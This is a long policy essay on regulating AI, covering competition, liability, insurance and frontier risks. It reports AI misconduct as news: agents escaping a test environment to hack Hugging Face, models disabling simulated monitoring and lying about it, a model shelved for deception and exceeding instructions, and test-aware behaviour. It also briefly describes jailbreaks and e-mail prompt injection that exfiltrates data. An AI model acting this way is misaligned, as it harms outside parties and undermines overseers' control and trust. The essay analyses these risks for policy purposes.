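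Wheeler divides the AI industry into four layers. Specialised chips do the calculations. Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. AI developers use it to train and run models. Applications use the models for particular tasks, such as drafting contracts or answering customers' questions.

A company that controls one layer can shut out competitors in the next. Suppose a start-up sells a legal research tool that relies on another company's model. If that company launches its own legal tool, it could charge the start-up more, give it slower service or withhold the latest version. Internet providers in 1995 had the same worry about telephone companies.

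Wheeler therefore wants an expert agency to enforce non-discrimination rules in advance. Owners of essential computing power and models would have to offer them to everyone on fair and transparent terms, and could not use bundles or default settings to keep rivals from reaching customers. Safety audits, consumer protection and antitrust cases would come afterwards. He thinks the non-discrimination rules must come first because nobody can audit systems they cannot see or test.

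That last step is doubtful, because inspectors who have access to a model can examine it whether or not the market is competitive. The FAA, for example, could inspect Boeing's aircraft even if Boeing had no competitors.

A duty to serve everyone may also conflict with safety. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners because it feared others would misuse it, which is discrimination in the ordinary sense. Wheeler makes an exception for safety and national security, but companies could abuse that exception. AT&T used to say that other makers' equipment might harm its network, until the FCC set technical standards in Part 68. A similar rule for AI would need a standard, which doesn't yet exist, for deciding which customers can safely have a dangerous model.

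### Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may tend toward monopoly, as telephone service did. Training a leading model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. Those customers also supply data that can improve the model and attract more customers. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to consider treating AI companies as public utilities, or to create a public competitor.

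Goldstein and Salib disagree. They accept that training is expensive but argue that the market is large enough to support several firms despite the cost. By their rough figures, OpenAI spent perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion a year to run its models, and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

Matching a leading AI model also costs far less than developing it first. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and was the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. DeepSeek's model was open-weight, meaning that the company published its trained parameters for anyone to copy and run. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million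 to match after two years. They argue that the first railway would not have kept its monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

They also doubt that users' data gives the leaders a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The quality of the problems matters most, and engineers can write them without having any customers.

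Prices and rankings support the view that the AI market is competitive. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for o3, its most capable model of early 2025. GPT-5, a better model released that August, cost $1.25 for the same amount. Within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim to the world's best model, which gave customers far more choice than telephone customers had in 1970.

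Goldstein and Salib disagree with Wheeler less than it seems. They discuss only models and acknowledge that chips and cloud computing are more concentrated. Wheeler also thinks models are becoming a commodity, and he expects their makers to seek profits in applications that customers find hard to leave. So the sixth condition holds fairly well for models today, but it might not last if a few companies controlled the computing power or if customers had built their work around one supplier's tools.

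Competition among models does not make them safe, and the two authors do not claim that it does. They name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as harms that governments should regulate. Low-cost imitation of models increases the first two dangers because it gives more people the same abilities.

### When competition works against safety

Competition was the remedy for AT&T's monopoly on telephone service. A company that cut long-distance prices or built a better handset took customers from AT&T and hurt almost no one else. In frontier AI, many people in the industry think competition is part of the problem, because a company that tests a model for longer gives its rivals time to overtake it.

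A pair of companies with invented profits shows how this can happen. If both test their new models fully, each makes $10 billion. A company that skips the tests takes $2 billion of business from its rival, but it also creates a risk of accidents that costs both companies $1.5 billion on average, through lawsuits and lost trust. If both skip the tests, neither gains customers and the two risks add up:

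| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Company skips tests | $10.5 billion | $7 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company makes $0.5 billion more by skipping the tests. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with $7 billion when they could have had $10 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, which would make the result worse.

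Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same comparison in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

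People who run these companies have reasons to blame competition for their own choices, and they can resist the pressure it creates. In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company may win customers by being careful, since businesses do not want an agent that breaks into other people's systems. But customers have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers, as the makers of insecure cameras found.

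### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and the companies to agree on safety standards for releases and perhaps on their pace. The next day he told CBS that the government would have to take part in the companies' talks, according to a Chinese report, 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement on the day the essay appeared.

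Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which gives subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to one company deciding to do so by itself or to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

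The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a similar class action by telephone and Internet subscribers, who said the Baby Bells had agreed not to enter one another's territories after the 1996 Act. The Court held that similar behaviour did not by itself suggest a conspiracy. Here the plaintiffs can point to executives who publicly endorsed a rival's proposal within hours, though supporting an idea is not the same as promising to carry it out.

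If there was an agreement, safety would be a weak defence. A society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the antitrust law.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the talks to stifle competition.

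Hawley's worry is reasonable. Companies allowed to discuss release dates could easily discuss prices too, and a slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

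A waiver limited to sharing test results and information about dangerous incidents would carry less risk than one covering release dates. A government rule would avoid the problem altogether, because companies don't conspire by obeying the same law. By November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Companies can usually agree on how to test a product without breaking antitrust law. But they may need the government's permission to agree not to release a model until it passes, which complicates the case for replacing regulation with voluntary standards.

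## Frontier AI: the size of possible harm and who would pay

Critics of light regulation say frontier AI fails two of the six conditions under which markets correct harm: the people harmed can refuse the product or get compensation, and the firm can pay. Most uses of AI meet both conditions well enough. If a chatbot gives someone bad tax advice, that person chose to use it and its maker can afford the damages. The critics are worried about three larger dangers: cyberattacks on systems that many people depend on, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems.

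### What has happened and what is forecast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on all three dangers up to December 2025, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. They could not tell how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection also raises the count. At that point, AI had mostly made familiar methods faster, and defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first. An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid or a payment system for weeks is still a forecast.

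In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of the test environment and, without anyone telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents copied private code and got into OpenAI's internal systems. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

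No biological attack made possible by AI is publicly known. Researchers have mostly measured knowledge and skill. One OpenAI model from 2025 did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early experiments found that AI gave novices little or no help with harmless stand-in tasks, but a later one, using models without safeguards, found substantial help. Novices would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much these obstacles reduce the danger. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted attempts to use its model Claude for bioweapon research (Linford, 2026, *The attacks on Claude, caught and disclosed in daylight*).

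Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that 2025 systems were not capable of this, although some models had disabled simulated monitoring in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it. The Hugging Face break-in went further, because the agents evaded real restrictions and harmed an outside company. But people regained control, so a lasting loss of control also remains a forecast.

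A large company could pay for any of the AI harms seen so far. The critics' case therefore rests on the forecasts.

### Who would be hurt

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. If somebody started a pandemic with an AI model's help, most victims would never have used the model, and many would live in countries where its developer has no office. In *The limits of liability* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice. A developer cannot bargain with all of these people in advance, as Coase's confectioner could with the doctor next door. The legal scholar Noam Kolt likewise thinks market forces are unlikely to deal with such risks, because developers would not bear the cost.

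The victims could sue, but they could collect only what the developer owns. For this reason, the firm in the earlier example, with $100 billion in assets, refused to spend $200 million on a precaution against a $1 trillion harm, although the precaution was worth $900 million to society. A catastrophe could cost far more than $1 trillion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion in deaths, illness and lost output. The firm's assets would cover less than 1 percent of that.

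In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He still wants lawsuits to be the main way of governing AI.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

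His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is

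0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives another $20 million. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe even though it could never pay for one.

The sum is right only if every deployment this dangerous ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and if one in a hundred does, it has to be $200 billion, which is more than the $100 billion firm can pay. The proposal therefore needs near misses to be fairly common, and Weil accepts that it fails if they are unlikely. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it could escape human control. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in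 *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected.

American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. A statute could remove that requirement, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation.

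Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before the system has failed, when less is known. This is a good answer to people who prefer a regulator, but it doesn't make a jury's estimate reliable.

Another difficulty is that punitive damages need an injured party who wants to go to trial, and a company that does business with AI developers may prefer a deal. The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, but the company's chief executive decided not to sue and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A public interest law group did sue in September (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to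 stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order would not make OpenAI pay for the harm that might have happened.

Some harms would never lead to a successful claim. Suppose a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the market leader responds by skipping safety tests and causes an accident. Weil does not think a court could hold the first company responsible. It would also be hard to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country.

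### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. He was still presenting this plan at Harvard in February 2026. Developers would start paying for risk as soon as they deployed a model, and the insurer, a more cautious company, would have its own money at stake. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer or its own investors agreed to cover the risk.

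Compulsory insurance can make a precaution worthwhile for a firm even if the cover is much smaller than the possible harm. Suppose the firm with $100 billion in assets must also carry $125 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected cost of claims. The $200 million precaution cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points. That lowers the premium by about $112 million and the firm's own expected loss by $90 million, so the precaution just pays for itself.

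But no insurer or group of insurers sells $125 billion of cover to one company. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest disaster insurers have ever paid for, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, and many insurers and reinsurers shared the bill. The insurer would also have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise, as Shavell showed, insurance could make developers less careful.

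Insurers have tried to limit even their ordinary exposure to AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

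The main worry is that many claims could arrive at once. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down on the same day, whereas one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of its users. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 10,000 losses.

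The developers themselves have little insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though some of its sources put the figure lower, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims. A few specialists are entering the market. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs badly. These policies help a business whose chatbot misleads customers, but the cover is far too small to matter in a catastrophe.

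Insurers may have adopted the exclusions because they lack the data to set a price, so the exclusions do not prove that they expect a disaster. American underwriters had also stopped covering steamboat boilers by 1842, and they resumed after federal inspection began. If Congress required insurance that nobody was selling, it would in effect ban deployment. Weil acknowledges that compulsory insurance is partly an advance rule.

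### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not build plants that could bankrupt them. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped their liability and promised public money for damages above the private coverage.

Since then Congress has mostly replaced the public money with a pool. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total is about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. The arrangement has covered the claims it has faced. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million.

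The pool gives each owner a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and compares their performance. AI developers might also watch one another if they shared the cost of an accident. But frontier developers are few, and if five of them split the cost of a $1 trillion harm equally, each would owe $200 billion.

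A lower cap would be affordable but would give firms less reason to take care. With a $16 billion cap, the firm in the example would have less to lose than it does in bankruptcy without one. The $200 million precaution would save it only about $14 million, even if it had to pay the whole $16 billion itself.

Nuclear plants are safe despite the cap on liability largely because the government licenses and inspects them. Weil therefore rejects the scheme as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do the same for a highly capable AI system, so he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves. He also thinks regulation almost entirely stifled the nuclear industry. Supporters of light AI regulation have a further reason to avoid this precedent, because the liability cap came with some of the strictest advance rules in American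 industry.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different exchange. A developer could choose to have a private body, authorised by the government, certify that it meets a high standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it for injuries caused by customers misusing its models. This avoids having to put a price on catastrophe, but victims of misuse would lose their claim against the only party likely to have money. Because several certifiers would compete, developers could also look for the most lenient one, as steamboat owners did with inspectors under the law of 1838. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

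### What developers already have to lose

These repairs may matter less than they seem, because a developer can suffer large losses without any court being involved. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, the $200 million precaution saves shareholders $450 million on average, so the company has good reason to take it. Victims could not collect the $500 billion, however, because it would disappear with the company's prospects.

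This fear also has limits, because shareholders would refuse a precaution that cost $600 million if it was worth only $450 million to them, even though it was worth $900 million to society. If the harm were as large as Covid-19's, the same reduction in risk would be worth $14.4 billion to society but still only $450 million to shareholders. Competitive pressure may further reduce what the company is willing to spend.

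On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had been too deceptive in tests and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in September, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

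Market discipline could explain this. A business does not want an agent that lies to it and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. But these faults harm the buyer, and market discipline works poorly when the harm falls on strangers.

OpenAI also had reason to fear the government. Over the summer it had limited the first release of another model to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #77*). After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), and in August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Supporters of light regulation could cite that subpoena as evidence for their view, since it came from existing law.

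The staff's own values may also have mattered. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release, and customers would seldom notice a problem that stayed inside. Hundreds of employees at the leading companies had signed the July statement about pacing AI development. But all three motives may have contributed, and a company would probably give the same public explanation whatever its motive.

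Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in the spring is better evidence that a company will give up sales to protect strangers. Many customers would have paid for the model, and the danger was mostly to other people's computers. The decision shows that a developer can act well without a rule, but other developers may not, and one careless company could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether the forecasts are too uncertain for law

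A sceptic can object that all these calculations start from invented probabilities. Nobody has observed a $1 trillion AI accident, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is. The $200 million precaution is a bargain if the chance of such an accident is one in a thousand, but a waste of money if it is one in a million. A law based on the higher probability would impose definite costs to prevent something that may never happen. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

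The expected loss can still be large when the probability is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the sceptics are right and a $1 trillion catastrophe is impossible, and an even chance that its probability is 0.2 percent. The average probability is 0.1 percent, so the expected loss is $1 billion, half what it would be if they rejected the sceptics' view entirely. Kolt adds that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that are hard to quantify, and he would give worst cases more weight than their probability alone suggests.

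This reply could be used to justify any rule, because anybody can imagine a large enough disaster, so there has to be some evidence that the danger is real. Bommasani and colleagues would accept modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already occurred. By that standard the case is strongest for cyberattacks, weaker for biological weapons and weakest for a permanent loss of control.

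The proposed rule also has to reduce the danger. A licensing system that cut a $1 billion expected loss by only 1 percent would be worth $10 million, and the delays alone could cost more than that.

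## Frontier AI: hidden capabilities, speed and irreversible release

A company that could pay for any harm still has little reason to prevent one that nobody will notice or trace to it. Even a careful company needs time to learn from a first accident before a worse one happens. Critics of light regulation think frontier AI makes harm harder to notice, trace and undo than the Internet did. Their argument took its usual form in a white paper whose contributors included staff of several AI companies. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described three problems:

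1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not find them before release.
2. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
3. Capabilities spread quickly, because developers publish models, rivals reproduce them and thieves may steal them.

Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and by the time it finds out, criminals or hostile governments may have a copy of the model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not seem to have abilities this dangerous, so their argument was partly a forecast.

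### What testing misses

A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as its developer adds computing power and data, but particular skills can seem to appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cite models that abruptly became able to unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi. Sceptics think many such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes a ten-step task about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 95 percent per step, it finishes about 60 percent of the time. Gradual improvement at each step therefore looks like a leap on a test that counts only finished tasks. The sceptics may well be right, but a hacker also needs every step to work, so a real danger could appear just as abruptly.

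Overall progress has been fairly steady since 2024. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, a developer cannot use an index of general ability to predict which dangerous skill will come next.

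A model can also become more capable after release without being changed. Users found that early chatbots solved more problems when told to think step by step, and a model with a calculator and a search engine does better than the same model alone. A test before release therefore measures only what the model can do with the techniques and tools available at the time. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. This supports Thierer's view that people learn about a technology by using it, but it also means that users may find a dangerous ability before the developer does. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that recent models often identify a task as a possible test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

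### How long discovery takes

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites during tests and internal use. The company called the impact minimal, and the tip was marked as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

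One false tip does trivial harm. The delay matters mainly because Anthropic was running the model itself and could examine what the model had done, which put it in a good position to notice. The owners of the computers that Morris's program disrupted in 1988 noticed within hours because their machines stopped working properly, but a false tip causes no malfunction that would lead anyone to look for the cause.

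Finding such cases takes a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the company searched records of its models for cases in which one had reached the open Internet during a hacking test. The search found four. The models' instructions described a simulation without Internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

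Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that the models never tried to hide their actions. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published evidence against it. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

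Anthropic could trace all these actions once it looked, because it had the records. A company that hosts its own models may find it easier to trace harm than an Internet provider did in the 1990s. Tracing harm is harder for victims. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's safety test probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. It also reports that American adults can spot pictures from AI models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, close to chance. Someone harmed by a faked picture may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was.

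Bommasani and colleagues propose addressing slow discovery with a system for reporting harms that appear after release. They think existing regulators could deal with some of the problems it uncovered, perhaps without new powers over AI. Supporters of light regulation could accept much of this, since it would strengthen after-the-fact remedies.

### Why safeguards on the model are weak

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the training. Some write prompts that trick a model into helping, a practice called jailbreaking. Others hide instructions in material the model will read. For example, an e-mail that looks harmless to its recipient can contain instructions for an AI assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem.

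The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, reject most of the critics' conclusions but are even more pessimistic on this point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A fraudster might use AI to search social media for a company's employees, pick a target and write a persuasive message, but marketing departments do all of these things too. These tasks are harmful only as part of the fraudster's overall plan, which the model may never have access to.

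They conclude that the main defences should protect the target. E-mail filters, browser warnings and staff training already stop many fraudulent messages, whoever writes them. Anderljung and colleagues also want governments to set standards for the model and how its developer releases it. Neither side expects a model's refusals to be enough, so they disagree about where to put the defences.

### The falling cost of a capability

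Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose that finding a serious flaw in a widely used program takes $10 million worth of work by AI agents. At that rate, the cost of the same work would be

$10 million ÷ 13 ≈ $770,000 after one year

$10 million ÷ 13² ≈ $59,000 after two years

Within two years, something that only a government or a large company could easily afford would be within reach of a small criminal gang.

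The 13-fold figure is only a rough guide. In Epoch's own example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a difficult science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of annual declines ranging from about 3-fold, for problems from one mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold, for some levels of performance. At the slowest of these rates, the $10 million job would still cost about $1 million after two years.

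Benchmark costs are also an imperfect measure of danger. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, whereas an attack may take many steps against a target that changes in response. Cheaper AI does not make laboratory equipment or controlled materials cheaper. Lower prices also help defenders, and they help criminals only if those criminals can access a capable model.

The Internet developed more slowly than frontier AI. Engineers had more than 20 years to work on ARPANET and its successors before most of the public went online. American telecommunications law changed even more slowly. After opening its first inquiry into computer services, the FCC took 14 years to reach a lasting distinction between basic and enhanced services. Congress passed the main telecommunications statute in 1934 and did not overhaul it until 1996.

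Lawmakers can move faster than that. California enacted SB 53 about a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and laws against fraud and hacking covered AI from the start. But Congress has debated frontier AI since 2023 without passing a federal framework. Falling costs can also make advance rules obsolete, a kind of problem Magaziner warned about in the 1990s. A law that applied only to work costing more than $10 million would miss equally dangerous work that cost less a year later.

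### Releases that nobody can take back

When a website has a security flaw, its owner can correct the code on the server, and every later visitor gets the corrected version. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can similarly add a filter, close a customer's account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable when it could not enforce the White House's export controls.

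Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. The developer cannot add a filter to those copies, see what people use them for or take them back. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals. If somebody uses a copy to break into a hospital's computers, the developer has no record that would help investigators find the attacker.

A developer can also lose control without choosing to publish. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. In March, researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, which cost them less than $600. They later took their model offline because of its cost and concerns about safety, but left the instructions for rebuilding it public. Anderljung and colleagues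 warn that such examples may not be typical. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

More recent evidence suggests that capabilities usually spread within a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A country that banned open-weight releases by its own companies would still face models published elsewhere, such as DeepSeek's.

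Open weights have large benefits. They make AI cheaper, and they let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. They also let academics study models that companies might otherwise keep private, which makes it easier to hold those companies to account. If thousands of applications depend on one closed model, a single weakness in it affects them all, much as computer worms once spread easily because so many machines ran Windows. Anderljung and colleagues themselves call open release an important public good, and would hold back only models with potentially dangerous abilities, until developers can show that releasing them is safe.

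Defenders can sometimes limit the harm from an open model even though nobody can reverse its release. If a model can find a hundred flaws in a hospital's software, but the hospital finds and fixes them all first, the copies in circulation become much less useful to an attacker. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. The argument for withholding model weights is therefore stronger for biological abilities than for hacking, although the evidence that AI gives attackers substantial help is weaker in biology.

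### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity and the Internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

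They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would be no help in catching sepsis before the doctor did. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the FDA also impose checks.

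Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it behaved deceptively in tests fits this account.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction for the dangers that remain. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from an accident or attack, for example by fixing software flaws sooner or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Restriction means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, through licences or a ban on open weights. They argue that restriction depends on a single barrier, which fails if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Restriction would also reduce competition and keep useful tools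 from defenders. Resilience would help against human attackers too, so the effort would not be wasted if the forecasts about AI proved wrong.

### How their predictions have fared

The essay predicts that AI's economic effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly. This prediction has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that AI's effects on employment had been slow. American unemployment was then below 5 percent and economic growth was about average.

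Reliability seems to be one obstacle to faster adoption. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan reported that AI agents had become dramatically more accurate over about two years but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. His measures of reliability included whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes and recognises its own failures. In November, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

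Other evidence points to faster change. Narayanan acknowledges that software engineers have adopted coding agents unusually quickly. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company would be unlikely to increase its spending that much unless it expected many more paying customers, although spending is not a direct measure of use.

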